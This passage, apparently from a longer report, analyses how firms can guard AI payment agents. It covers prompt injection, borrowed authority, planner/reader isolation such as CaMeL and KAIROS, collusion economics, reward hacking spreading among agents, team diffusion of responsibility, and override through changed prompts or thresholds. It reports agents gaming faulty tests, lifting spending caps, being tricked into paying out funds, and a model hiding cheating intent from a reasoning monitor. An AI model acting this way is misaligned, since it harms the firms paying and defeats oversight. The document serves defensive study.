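Real attempts to manipulate an agent are not independent. VentureBeat reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, in which single attempts on an agent operating a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Independent attempts would have reached the higher rate after eight tries, so many of the later attempts probably failed for the same reasons as the earlier ones. Newer models resist manipulation much better. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, gives an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared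 with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

A criminal who tried 200 stories on the same clerk would make her suspicious long before the last one, but an agent that starts each invoice in a fresh session doesn't remember previous attempts. The firm can compensate by using ordinary software to count the blocked attempts from each sender and hold everything from that sender after the second or third.

Planted text can also travel from the maker to the checker. If the maker passes on the whole file, including the invoice and the email, the checker reads the same hidden instruction. Separate sessions and accounts don't prevent this. Mao and colleagues cite experiments in which planted text made an agent copy it into its own messages, spreading it through a network of agents from a single entry point. They also warn that if several agents must sign a payment but all run on the same model, one attack might compromise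 them all.

Using different models can help more against manipulation than against honest mistakes. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same planted text, either in the data a tool returned or in the tool's description, which a model reads before deciding whether to use the tool. An outsider could write the description if, say, the firm connected its agent to a supplier's ordering tool.

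| Model | Attacks that succeeded through returned data | Attacks that succeeded through the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

If one of these models were the maker and the other the checker, the text could have fooled both in at most 8.8% of cases through the data and 6.8% through the description. With two copies of Gemini, it could have fooled both through the description in up to 74.6% of cases. Most models differ less than these two. The researchers also used a fixed text, whereas an attacker who knew about both models could write a text for each and plant them together.

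The study's results also make it harder to choose the safer model. On the benchmark's bank tasks, moving the text from one location to the other reversed the safety ranking of 43 of the 78 pairs of models.

### False facts, false instructions and borrowed authority

An attacker can get an agent to make a payment by deceiving it about facts, giving it false instructions, or using authority the agent legitimately has.

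| Problem | Example with the boxes | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believes a false fact | The email claims that the supplier has changed banks | Evidence from another source, such as a call-back |
| The agent follows a false instruction | A hidden line in the invoice tells the agent to skip the delivery check | Keeping outside text away from the model that chooses actions |
| Someone borrows the agent's authority | A warehouse employee who may not make payments asks the payment agent to pay a friend's firm | Checking what the person asking is allowed to do |

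These controls can't replace one another. An agent that ignores every instruction in the email may still treat the account change as real. A call-back doesn't stop the warehouse employee, because his friend's firm will confirm its account number. Checking who made the request doesn't catch a hidden line in an invoice that the treasurer herself asked the agent to pay.

Security specialists call an agent with borrowed authority a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs. The compiler had permission to write to a folder that also contained the computer's billing records. A user without that permission asked it to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

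*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any agent that follows planted instructions, because such an agent also uses its own permissions for somebody else's purpose. The narrower meaning is more useful here because nobody has to deceive the payment agent in the warehouse example. The request is genuine, and the employee may even give his real name.

A firm can prevent this by letting the agent do only what both it and the person asking may do:

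allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the actions that appear in both sets. If the agent can read and pay invoices, and the employee can read invoices and report deliveries, the agent may only read invoices when acting for the employee. If one agent passes a request to another, the software should also include the permissions of everyone earlier in the chain in the intersection.

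The software has to identify the user making a request without relying on the agent. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that requires users to sign each message with a secret key. Every request the agent makes to a tool must refer to the latest signed message, and the gateway applies the permissions of the user who signed it. A line in an email that claims to come from the treasurer doesn't change those permissions.

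Kodathala, who designed the gateway, tested it on nine cases from a two-week study in which 20 researchers tried to misuse agents with access to email, files and chat. The gateway blocked all nine, while a policy that checked the details of each action but not the user's identity blocked four. Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway can't by itself stop an agent from following planted instructions under the current user's authority.

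It can also be bypassed. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in tools switched on, the model used those and never consulted the gateway.

### Attack rates on AgentDojo's bank tasks

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, includes a simulated bank where an agent handles everyday work such as paying bills and refunding contacts. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), which builds on AgentDojo, the bank section pairs each of 16 user tasks with nine attacker goals, for 144 cases. In 11 of the 16 tasks, the user leaves some details open, so the agent has to find them elsewhere.

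Current models resist the standard attacks well. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found that plain planted commands succeeded at most 0.1% of the time on every model tested except the small Llama 3.1 8B (13.4%). The tests used AgentDojo's tools, including those for moving money. Kodathala tried 20 combinations of bank task and attack on each of two 2026 models. No attack succeeded, but 20 failures per model are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

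A low attack success rate can also mean that an agent isn't doing much. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the normal instructions, but the model often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification, so they could test the attacks properly. A firm may prefer an agent that asks, but it should test the agent with the instructions it will have at work, because an agent told to stop asking questions may be easier to manipulate.

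Standard attacks are also easier to resist than ones that adapt. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* mainly covers planted text that takes effect only after a later trigger, which a test with plain commands would miss. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites each failed attack over six rounds. Without any defense, these attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases against GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, so newer models may resist them better.

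In other recent tests, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten frontier models bypassed their users' policies and lifted spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). If an agent can lift a cap, the cap gives no protection once someone has manipulated the agent, even if the model does well on AgentDojo.

Fixed rules outside the model worked better in Kodathala's bank tests. The gateway blocked all seven payments and other actions that the agents attempted on an attacker's behalf. It also blocked one legitimate payment because the payee wasn't on the approved list, but a firm would want to stop and check a first payment to a new payee anyway.

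### Two agents that lost money

Public cases of manipulated agents losing real money mostly involve cryptocurrency. In November 2024, an agent called Freysa controlled a pool of cryptocurrency worth about $47,000 and had instructions never to give it away. Players paid a fee for each message trying to persuade it to do so. The first 481 messages failed, but the 482nd misrepresented what the agent's payment tool did, and the agent sent that player the whole pool.

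Freysa was a game, so this was a prize rather than a theft, but it still clearly shows how little an instruction protects money when attackers can keep trying. The agent alone decided whether to pay. A fixed rule limiting payments to approved addresses would have blocked the payment triggered by the 482nd message, regardless of how many attempts came before it.

In March 2025 aixbt, an agent with its own social media account and digital wallet, sent away about $106,000 in cryptocurrency (55.5 ether). Its maintainer said that an attacker had broken into its control dashboard and queued two false requests, and that nobody had manipulated the model itself. The attack resembles borrowed authority more than prompt injection. A model that resisted every planted instruction could have made the same payment, because the requests came through a channel it was supposed to obey.

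Two cryptocurrency cases can't show how often agents that pay suppliers lose money. Companies rarely have a reason to publish such losses, and they might record a payment caused by planted text as ordinary invoice fraud.

### The evidence for different attacks

Mao and colleagues tried to organize what researchers know about attacks on agents that buy, sell and trade. They collected 142 papers, protocol documents and reports, and derived 12 ways a weakness in one part of a system can cause harm in another. For each, they separate direct evidence (a confirmed incident or a working demonstration) from derived evidence, such as related work that makes the attack plausible.

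| Attack | Works listed as direct evidence | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the agent send a payment | 3 | Immediate risk |
| A tool gives the agent false data, and it decides wrongly | 3 | Immediate risk |
| A tool changes the payment after the agent has decided correctly | 3 | Immediate risk |
| A compromised plug-in secretly alters payments | 2 | Immediate risk |
| A hidden flaw trained into the model defeats a spending check | 1 | Speculative |
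| A gap in regulation makes money laundering possible | 1 | Speculative |

Our firm needs different controls for false data and changed payments. Evidence from a second source can expose a false delivery count, but it can't catch a tool that replaces the account number after the supervisor has approved the right one. Binding the approval to the exact payment catches the replacement but not the false count.

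The grading is helpful but rough. Mao and colleagues say that the speculative attacks have fewer directly supporting works, yet some attacks that they don't call speculative, such as planted text that makes an agent misuse its signing key, also have only one. The direct evidence also includes the Model Context Protocol, which is a standard for connecting agents to tools, not an incident or an attack. A successful demonstration proves that an attack can work without showing how common it is. A firm can use the table to decide what to test first, but not to estimate its likely losses.

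### Keeping outside text away from the planner

Training a model to ignore planted instructions makes them less likely to work. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, instead tries to ensure that the model choosing the actions never reads them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program. For our invoice, it could work like this:

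1. An employee asks the system to pay the box supplier's latest invoice. The planner, a model that sees this request but no outside documents, writes a short program. It lists every step, from fetching the invoice to sending the payment.
2. The reader, a second model with no tools, reads the invoice and fills in fixed fields, such as the quantity and price.
3. An ordinary program called the interpreter carries out the plan. It tags each piece of data with its source and with who may see it.
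4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against the firm's rules. It refuses the payment if, for example, the account number came from the email.

A hidden instruction can still influence the reader, but the reader can't send a payment or write to the planner. At worst, the reader puts something false in a field. The planner has already written the steps, so the instruction can't add a new payment or remove the delivery check.

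Nikolaou and colleagues write the rule for payments as a formula, given here in a slightly simplified form:

AG(send money ⇒ ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted))

AG means "at every point in every possible run", ⇒ means "implies", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". A value is tainted if it came from an untrusted source or depends on a value that did. So the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from outside text.

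Under this rule, the interpreter would refuse to pay the $45,600, because the three-way match uses the quantity and price on the invoice, which taints the whole amount. But the match takes the lowest quantity and the lowest price, so a false invoice can only reduce the payment. Our firm can safely exempt amounts that the match calculates, as long as the order and the delivery count come from the firm's own systems. The rule should still apply to the account number.

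Before a plan runs, CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, also checks the order of its steps. A firm could use it to reject any plan that pays a changed account before a call-back. The researchers wrote seven plans for a security team, each breaking a different rule, such as the rule to ask for human approval before acting. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, though the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not built to express.

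A check like this can confirm that a plan includes a call-back, but not that anyone answered the phone. The payment software should therefore also require a record of the call before it pays.

### The cost in completed tasks

*KAIROS* compares several defenses on all 97 user tasks and 629 attacks in AgentDojo. KAIROS is also the name of the researchers' own system. The agent in these tests was GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that is much easier to manipulate than current ones.

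| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 44.6% | 87.6% |
| A separate model that looks for planted instructions | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without a defense. These results contradict an earlier survey, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. CaMeL also performed poorly when Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, completing 49 of the 97 tasks and only six of the 16 bank tasks.

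Some of these failures come from the models rather than from CaMeL's rules. In 22 of the 97 tasks, both CaMeL and CaMeLoT allowed the plan to run, but it didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planner would probably do better on these. In the bank section, however, both systems blocked six tasks, probably because many of the bank tasks take details such as the payee from a document, and such details count as untrusted under the rules.

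CaMeL should interfere with a firm's work less than it did in these tests. Hempel and colleagues ran every defense without human help, so each blocked action stayed blocked, whereas a firm could send it to a supervisor. Most supplier payments also go to accounts already on file and follow the same steps every time. CaMeL is a poor fit for work where each step depends on what the agent has just read, such as investigating a disputed bill, because the planner must write the steps in advance.

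KAIROS lets an agent complete more tasks by delaying uncertain actions instead of refusing them. Ordinary software releases an action if its details come from trusted sources and holds it if it can't determine whether they do. The agent continues working where it can, and a second model or a person decides whether to release the held action before it takes effect. When KAIROS refused every uncertain action, the agent completed 42.7% of tasks. The second model restored about half of the completed tasks, with no measurable rise in successful attacks.

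The second model reads outside text, so an attacker can try to deceive it too. KAIROS let through 8.8% of attacks that adapted to the defense. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's own. An employee who writes "pay whatever the attached invoice says" creates the same vulnerability. "Pay what we owe on this order" is safer, because the firm's own records determine the amount and the payee.

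### Dividing information as well as permissions

Segregation of duties normally divides permissions among people, but CaMeL also restricts the information each part of the system receives. The planner can use tools but never receives the supplier's email, which goes to a reader that has no tools. If the firm divided only the permissions, the maker and the checker could both read the email, and it could mislead them both.

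Zhang and colleagues also restrict information in the other direction. Their temporary agents that deal with outsiders start with no private information and must request each item through a filter. An agent that only reads supplier invoices doesn't need to know the firm's bank balance or its approval limits. If planted text takes over such an agent, it can't reveal that payments under $5,000 go through without a supervisor's approval.

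Accountants sometimes divide information too. Some firms leave the quantities off the warehouse's copy of the purchase order so that the clerk has to count what arrives. A clerk who could see that the firm had ordered 400 boxes might sign for 400 without counting, even if only 380 had arrived.

A checking agent doesn't need the supplier's wording. It can use the firm's own records, along with the quantity and price from the invoice, passed in fields that accept only numbers. These fields can still contain false numbers, but they leave almost no room for an instruction. If the checker also needs to confirm that the maker read the invoice correctly, a separate reader without tools can extract the numbers again.

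## Collusion, override and the absence of deterrence

Dividing permissions and information makes it harder for an outsider to fool everyone at once. It does little against collusion, where the maker and the checker cheat together, or override, where someone with power over a control switches it off or orders staff to ignore it. Segregation of duties assumes that collusion is hard or risky (premise 5) and that nobody can override the rule unseen (premise 6).

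### What collusion costs an employee

Suppose the dishonest approver with a friend at the supplier still wants the extra $2,400, but the firm now checks invoices against the warehouse's count. She needs the warehouse clerk to change the count, which creates several costs for her:

- She has to ask the clerk, who may report her.
- The clerk will want a share. Split three ways, the $2,400 comes to $800 each.
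- No court will enforce their deal, so the clerk could take the money and confess, or come back for more.
- If the firm finds out, she may lose her job and face prosecution.

The economist Gary Becker expressed the last of these as a simple comparison in 1968. Cheating pays if

g > p × F

where g is the gain, p is the chance of punishment and F is what the cheater would pay to avoid the punishment. If the approver gains $800 and would pay $40,000 to keep her job and stay out of court, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment passes 2%.

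*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) gives three reasons people obey rules: fear of punishment, respect for whoever made the rule, and social norms. The last two can hold even when the gain from breaking a rule (g) is larger than the probability of being caught times the penalty (p × F).

### Tirole's supervisor

The price of an accomplice is the subject of a well-known economic model. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, presented it as a working paper and published it in a journal the next year. It has three parties: a principal who owns the business, a worker, and a supervisor who checks on the worker. (Tirole calls the worker the agent.) The core of the model is as follows:

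1. The worker's output depends on his effort and on how easy the job is. The principal sees only the output.
2. When the job is easy, the worker can pretend that it is hard and do less for the same pay. This is worth g to him.
3. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how easy the job is. She can hide the proof but can't forge it.
4. If the proof would expose the worker, he will pay her up to g to say that she found nothing.
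5. To prevent this, the principal must offer her a reward r for the proof that is at least as large as the bribe: r ≥ g.

The principal can also change the worker's contract so that he gains less from pretending, which makes the secret less valuable. Either way, honest supervision costs more than the supervisor's salary. Later versions of the model assume that only a fraction k of a bribe benefits the supervisor, because secret payments are awkward to make and to spend. The condition then becomes r ≥ k × g, where r is the supervisor's reward and g is the value of the secret. If the secret is worth $2,400 and half of any bribe is lost, a reward of $1,200 is enough.

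A worker might also pay the supervisor in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility and finds that the principal can ignore it if checking is cheap and likely to turn something up. This suits software well, because a program that compares every invoice with the warehouse's count costs almost nothing to run. There is therefore little excuse for skipping the check.

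### Losses with and without collusion

Employees often collude despite the risks. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), draws on 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each case is the largest employee fraud that the responding fraud examiner had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
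|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

This is roughly what we would expect if segregation of duties limits what one person can steal, but the figures don't prove that collusion causes the larger losses. A large theft may need more people, and some kinds of fraud, such as bribery, nearly always require two people. The survey also can't include thefts that employees gave up because they couldn't find a partner, and premise 5 would matter most for those thefts.

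Many accomplices don't work for the firm. Suppliers made up 29% of them and customers 11%. Dividing duties inside the firm doesn't restrict suppliers, and the median loss was $240,000 when a supplier took part, compared with $200,000 when another employee did.

### Laboratory tests of the four-eyes rule

The four-eyes rule requires two people to make a decision together. Governments and companies recommend it to curb corruption, but the experimental evidence for it is mixed.

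In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), 192 participants in Munich played a bribery game that was described in neutral words. One player, the briber, could send an official up to 12 units of money, which tripled before reaching her. The official could reject the transfer or keep it. If she kept it, she could then pay 4 units to give the briber 16, and doing so cost outsiders 24. The same players played together for ten rounds.

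In two of the four versions, a pair of officials decided together. If they still disagreed after two votes and a minute of online chat, the corrupt deal failed, so an honest official could always block it.

| Who decided | Corrupt deals that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% |
| Two officials sharing the tripled bribe | 42% |

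If each official had independently agreed to 25% of deals, both would have agreed to only about 6% (0.25 × 0.25). Instead, adding a second official made corruption more common. Schikora concluded from the chat messages that the pairs' interest in profit displaced their concern for outsiders. Pairs also seemed better at working out that returning a favor would bring larger bribes in later rounds.

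The game tests dual approval more than segregation of duties, because both officials had the same job and the same information. It also replaced the risk of punishment with a fixed cost of 4 units, so it left out most of what deters a real official.

In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side. This had no effect when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten's *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* counts three experiments on the four eyes principle. Two found more corruption under it, and one found less.

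*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) points out that a partner can make people more honest by watching them, but that collaboration is also a moral norm and can compete with honesty. So it seems sensible for a firm to give the second person a different job and different evidence, and to keep the two from settling disagreements in private. Many teams of agents do the opposite by default, with every agent posting to one shared chat.

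### Which costs remain for agents

| Cost to employees | Does it apply to agents? |
|---|---|
| A colleague may refuse and report the request | Yes, if the other agent behaves differently. A copy of the same model will often respond as the first one did |
| The partners must divide the money | No. One cleared invoice can count as success for both |
| A partner may confess or demand more | Hardly, unless the agents remember earlier transactions |
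| They may lose their jobs, savings or freedom | No. Any loss falls on the firm and the people behind the agents |

The first row depends on how similar the agents are. The formula for innocent shared errors also applies to willingness to cheat. Suppose a model would go along with a false delivery count in 1% of cases. Two unrelated checkers would both go along in 1 case in 10,000, while two copies with a correlation of 0.9 would both do so in about 90 in 10,000. An agent that can start its own checker and tell it what to approve doesn't need a willing partner.

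Tirole's condition, r ≥ g, assumes that the supervisor wants money. An AI agent doesn't, but it still pursues a goal. If a firm tells both the maker and the checker to clear invoices quickly, letting a bad invoice through serves both their goals without a bribe. The firm can avoid this at little cost by giving the checker a different goal, such as finding errors the firm has planted, with a penalty for false alarms.

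Whether punishment deters an agent also depends on the agent's goals. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents with rules, crimes and sanctions. In one of its studies, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty.

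Anchor's case shows that a penalty deters only if it interferes with something the agent is trying to do, though we can't generalize from one quarrelsome character to how agents respond to sanctions. A firm can still protect its money by revoking an agent's access to the bank, but this doesn't deter anyone. The next copy of the same model will start with the same tendencies and usually no memory of what happened to the last one.

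### Cheating that spreads without an agreement

Agents may cheat without colluding. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The agent was told not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer.

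Many of the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The figures below come from several of the experiments, so the comparison is approximate.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
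| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The agents in the third row had the same model and the same rule against cheating as those in the second. Vaid offers two explanations. The agents may have taken the "accepted" label as permission, or they may have learned from the record how to pass. Both probably contributed. The label made a large difference, but about a third of agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had almost always rejected.

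Agents also cheated when they had no example to follow. Vaid told 68 single agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated. Of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbors, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped mainly before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.

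The equivalent in our firm might be an agent that can't find a delivery count and enters 400 to get the invoice past the three-way match. If the payment goes through, every other agent can see in the shared log that the method works. No agent has to recruit another, promise a share or risk betrayal, so none of the obstacles behind premise 5 apply.

A firm can limit the spread of cheating by showing agents only the parts of each other's work that they need. This limit should cover rejected proposals as well as accepted ones, although Vaid has not tested whether removing rejected proposals from the record stops the copying. Fresh sessions also seem to help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases if they continued in the same conversation. The rate was 39% if a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, not far above the 32% among agents whose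 first problem had come with an empty record.

### Problems that belong to nobody's task

A check can also fail because each party assumes the problem is someone else's, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same work to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers.

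In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set goals of catching at least 95% of cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

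| Claude model | Team's safety score compared with a single agent's |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | about 59 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point lower |

On a second task, a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on different work.

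Agents in the sepsis teams mostly kept to their own part of the program. Compared with single agents, the teams less often ran the whole program on real data, less often discovered that it was missing sick patients, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did discover it. Controlling for these three behaviors reduced the single agent's advantage across all the models from 24 points to 4. The evidence is weaker on the news task. Also, the language model that labeled the behaviors had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels.

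Segregation of duties makes this problem more likely, because each party is supposed to do its own job and leave the others alone. That is how four employees with separate duties could pay for 20 missing boxes. The supervisor in Bac and Kucuksenel's paper has to be bribed not to look, whereas these agents didn't look because it wasn't part of their task.

Extra reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. The best remedy was a written safety specification and one agent responsible for the whole system's safety. But that agent could change any file, and in a payment system an agent with that much access would hold every duty. A safer version for our firm would be an agent that can read the order, delivery count, invoice and payment, and stop the payment if they disagree, but can't edit anything or make payments. Srinivasan and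 colleagues didn't test an agent with such limited powers.

Neither *Aligning AI Teams* nor Vaid studied payment fraud. All of Vaid's tasks and the main ones in *Aligning AI Teams* involved writing software, and both sets of experiments gave agents goals that they could not honestly reach. Agents processing ordinary invoices rarely face such goals. The results are most relevant when something is missing and the agent has been told to finish anyway, as with the forced balances in AccountingBench.

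### The case for trusting agents more than employees

There are good reasons to expect less theft from agents than from people. The most obvious is that agents have no private use for money. According to ACFE, 39% of the fraudsters in its survey were living beyond their means and 29% had financial difficulties. An agent has no mortgage to pay and no friend at the supplier. (The firm does lose some warning signs, since 84% of fraudsters showed at least one suspicious behavior, and an agent will never arrive in a new sports car.)

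Agents' conversations are also easier to monitor than employees'. Two employees can plan a theft in the car park, but agents on a firm's own system can communicate only through channels that the firm provides and can record or close. This monitoring has two limits. Vaid's agents copied cheats from a work record without exchanging a message. A record of what an agent wrote also may not reveal why it acted. Vaid cites research in which developers trained a model with a monitor that penalized signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intention.

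A firm can test an agent as often as it likes, whereas it couldn't keep offering a clerk fake bribes. It can, for example, give the agent 3,000 suspicious invoices overnight. If the agent passes every one, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate on invoices like those is below about 0.1%.

One model in Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. By the same calculation, its true rate of cheating in that situation could still be as high as 3.5%. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. A firm should run experiments like these on its whole team of agents, with the shared records they will have at work, and repeat them when the model changes.

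The optimistic case is convincing for theft planned for personal gain. It is less convincing for going along with bad work, which requires neither greed nor a plan. A firm that replaces clerks with agents should probably worry less about embezzlement and more about checkers that approve whatever the others have approved.

### Override at WorldCom

An executive who can order a subordinate to make a false entry doesn't need to find a willing partner. ACFE's examiners named override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases, second only to a lack of controls (33%). Owners and executives committed 16% of the frauds but caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees.

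The best-known example is the US telephone company WorldCom, which paid other companies large fees to carry its calls. In 2001 and early 2002, its chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, had the accounting staff record billions of dollars of these fees as assets instead of expenses, which turned losses into profits on paper. When the company admitted this in June 2002, it put the amount at $3.8 billion.

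WorldCom divided duties among different people, and Sullivan did not have to post the entries himself. Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, two of the accountants who helped make them, had doubts and thought about resigning, but they stayed and did as their superiors asked. Vinson later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five months in prison. The company's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found the entries and reported them to the board's audit committee.

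The accountants were not sharing a profit, so the costs of collusion gave little protection. The remaining protection was their ability to object, remember what had happened and tell someone outside the chain of command.

### Override by changing a setting

With agents, an executive or engineer can get a similar result without giving anyone an order.

| Change | Possible effect on the invoice | Equivalent with staff |
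|---|---|---|
| Prompt: "Accept the supplier's delivery note as proof" | The agent reports that 400 boxes arrived | Telling a clerk to ignore the warehouse |
| Threshold: supervisor's approval needed above $50,000 instead of $5,000 | The payment no longer goes to the supervisor | Raising a clerk's signing limit |
| Model version: a newer or cheaper model | The agent handles a missing delivery count differently | Replacing the clerk overnight |
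| Permissions: the paying agent may edit the supplier file | One agent can change the account and then pay it | Giving the treasurer control of the supplier list |

A payment gate limits the damage from the first and third changes because it runs the three-way match regardless of the agent's conclusions. The other two changes are more dangerous because they weaken the gate or the division of duties around it.

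Changing a setting is easier than what Sullivan did. He needed several people to post entries repeatedly, and each could have refused. An edited prompt applies to every later invoice, and the agent that follows it won't worry about whether to tell the auditors. Whoever edited the prompt can also restore the old wording once the money has gone.

On the other hand, it can be easier to prove. A spoken order may leave no trace, while a version history can record a change's exact wording, time and author. This works only if the person making the change can't edit the history.

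A model's supplier may update it to a new version without any decision by the firm. This isn't override, because nobody meant to weaken a control. But as with override, the firm is left with a control that no longer works as it did when staff tested it.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

In February 2026, COSO applied its framework to such systems in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*. It tells companies to separate the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve or review its outputs. Otherwise, the supervisor in our invoice example could rewrite the agent's prompt to get the result she wants and then approve that result.

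The guidance treats prompts, thresholds and data connections as settings that need the same care as the rest of a company's financial software. A company should record every version, require approval for changes and be able to restore an earlier version. It should also assess the risk that someone could change these settings to commit fraud.

One example concerns an agent that reconciles accounts and posts the results. It works like this:

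1. The agent proposes a match between two records, with a confidence score.
2. If the score is above a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy, the system posts it automatically.
3. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to judge it.
4. Nobody can change the threshold alone. A change needs approval from several parties and a record of the evidence for it.
5. After a change, staff check a sample of the new postings and watch for changes in the model's behavior.

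Steps 4 and 5 address what COSO calls threshold creep, in which a company gradually automates more than it should. Suppose that at a threshold of 95% the system posts 8,000 of 10,000 items a month and gets 8 of them wrong. Lowering the threshold to 85% adds 1,500 items, of which 2% are wrong. The change saves the staff 1,500 reviews, which everyone notices, and adds 30 false entries, which nobody notices unless somebody takes a sample. (The numbers are invented.)

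Under the guidance, if an AI system matches entries to documents and a manager approves the posting from the AI output alone, the company is relying on the AI as part of its control. It then needs the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting, including a record of the prompt, settings and model version. If the manager repeats the match on all or some of the items, the company needs less evidence about the AI.

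The WorldCom case suggests that approval by several parties is a weak protection if they all report to the executive who wants the change. For the settings that matter most, such as payment limits and permission to edit the supplier file, at least one approver should be outside that executive's chain of command, or the internal auditors should receive every change automatically.

### Who answers for an agent's payment

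Since nobody can fine or imprison an agent, the law has to act on the people and organizations behind it. *Guardrails Between Agents* likewise concludes that courts, contracts, liability and regulation still apply to the organizations that run agents.

If our firm's agent sends $48,000 by mistake using the firm's own credentials, the firm normally bears the loss. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted for transfers of this kind, a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally treat the payment as the customer's own. The firm also usually can't get out of a purchase on the grounds that software made it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

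In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but a company whose agent makes payments would have even less reason to expect a different ruling.

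Responsibility for the books works in a similar way. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act requires the company to maintain controls and forbids any person to "knowingly circumvent" them. An engineer who raises a threshold to get a payment past the supervisor could break that rule, but one who raises it carelessly probably wouldn't. The agent can't break it because it isn't a person in law. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must also personally certify its financial reports, whatever software prepared them.

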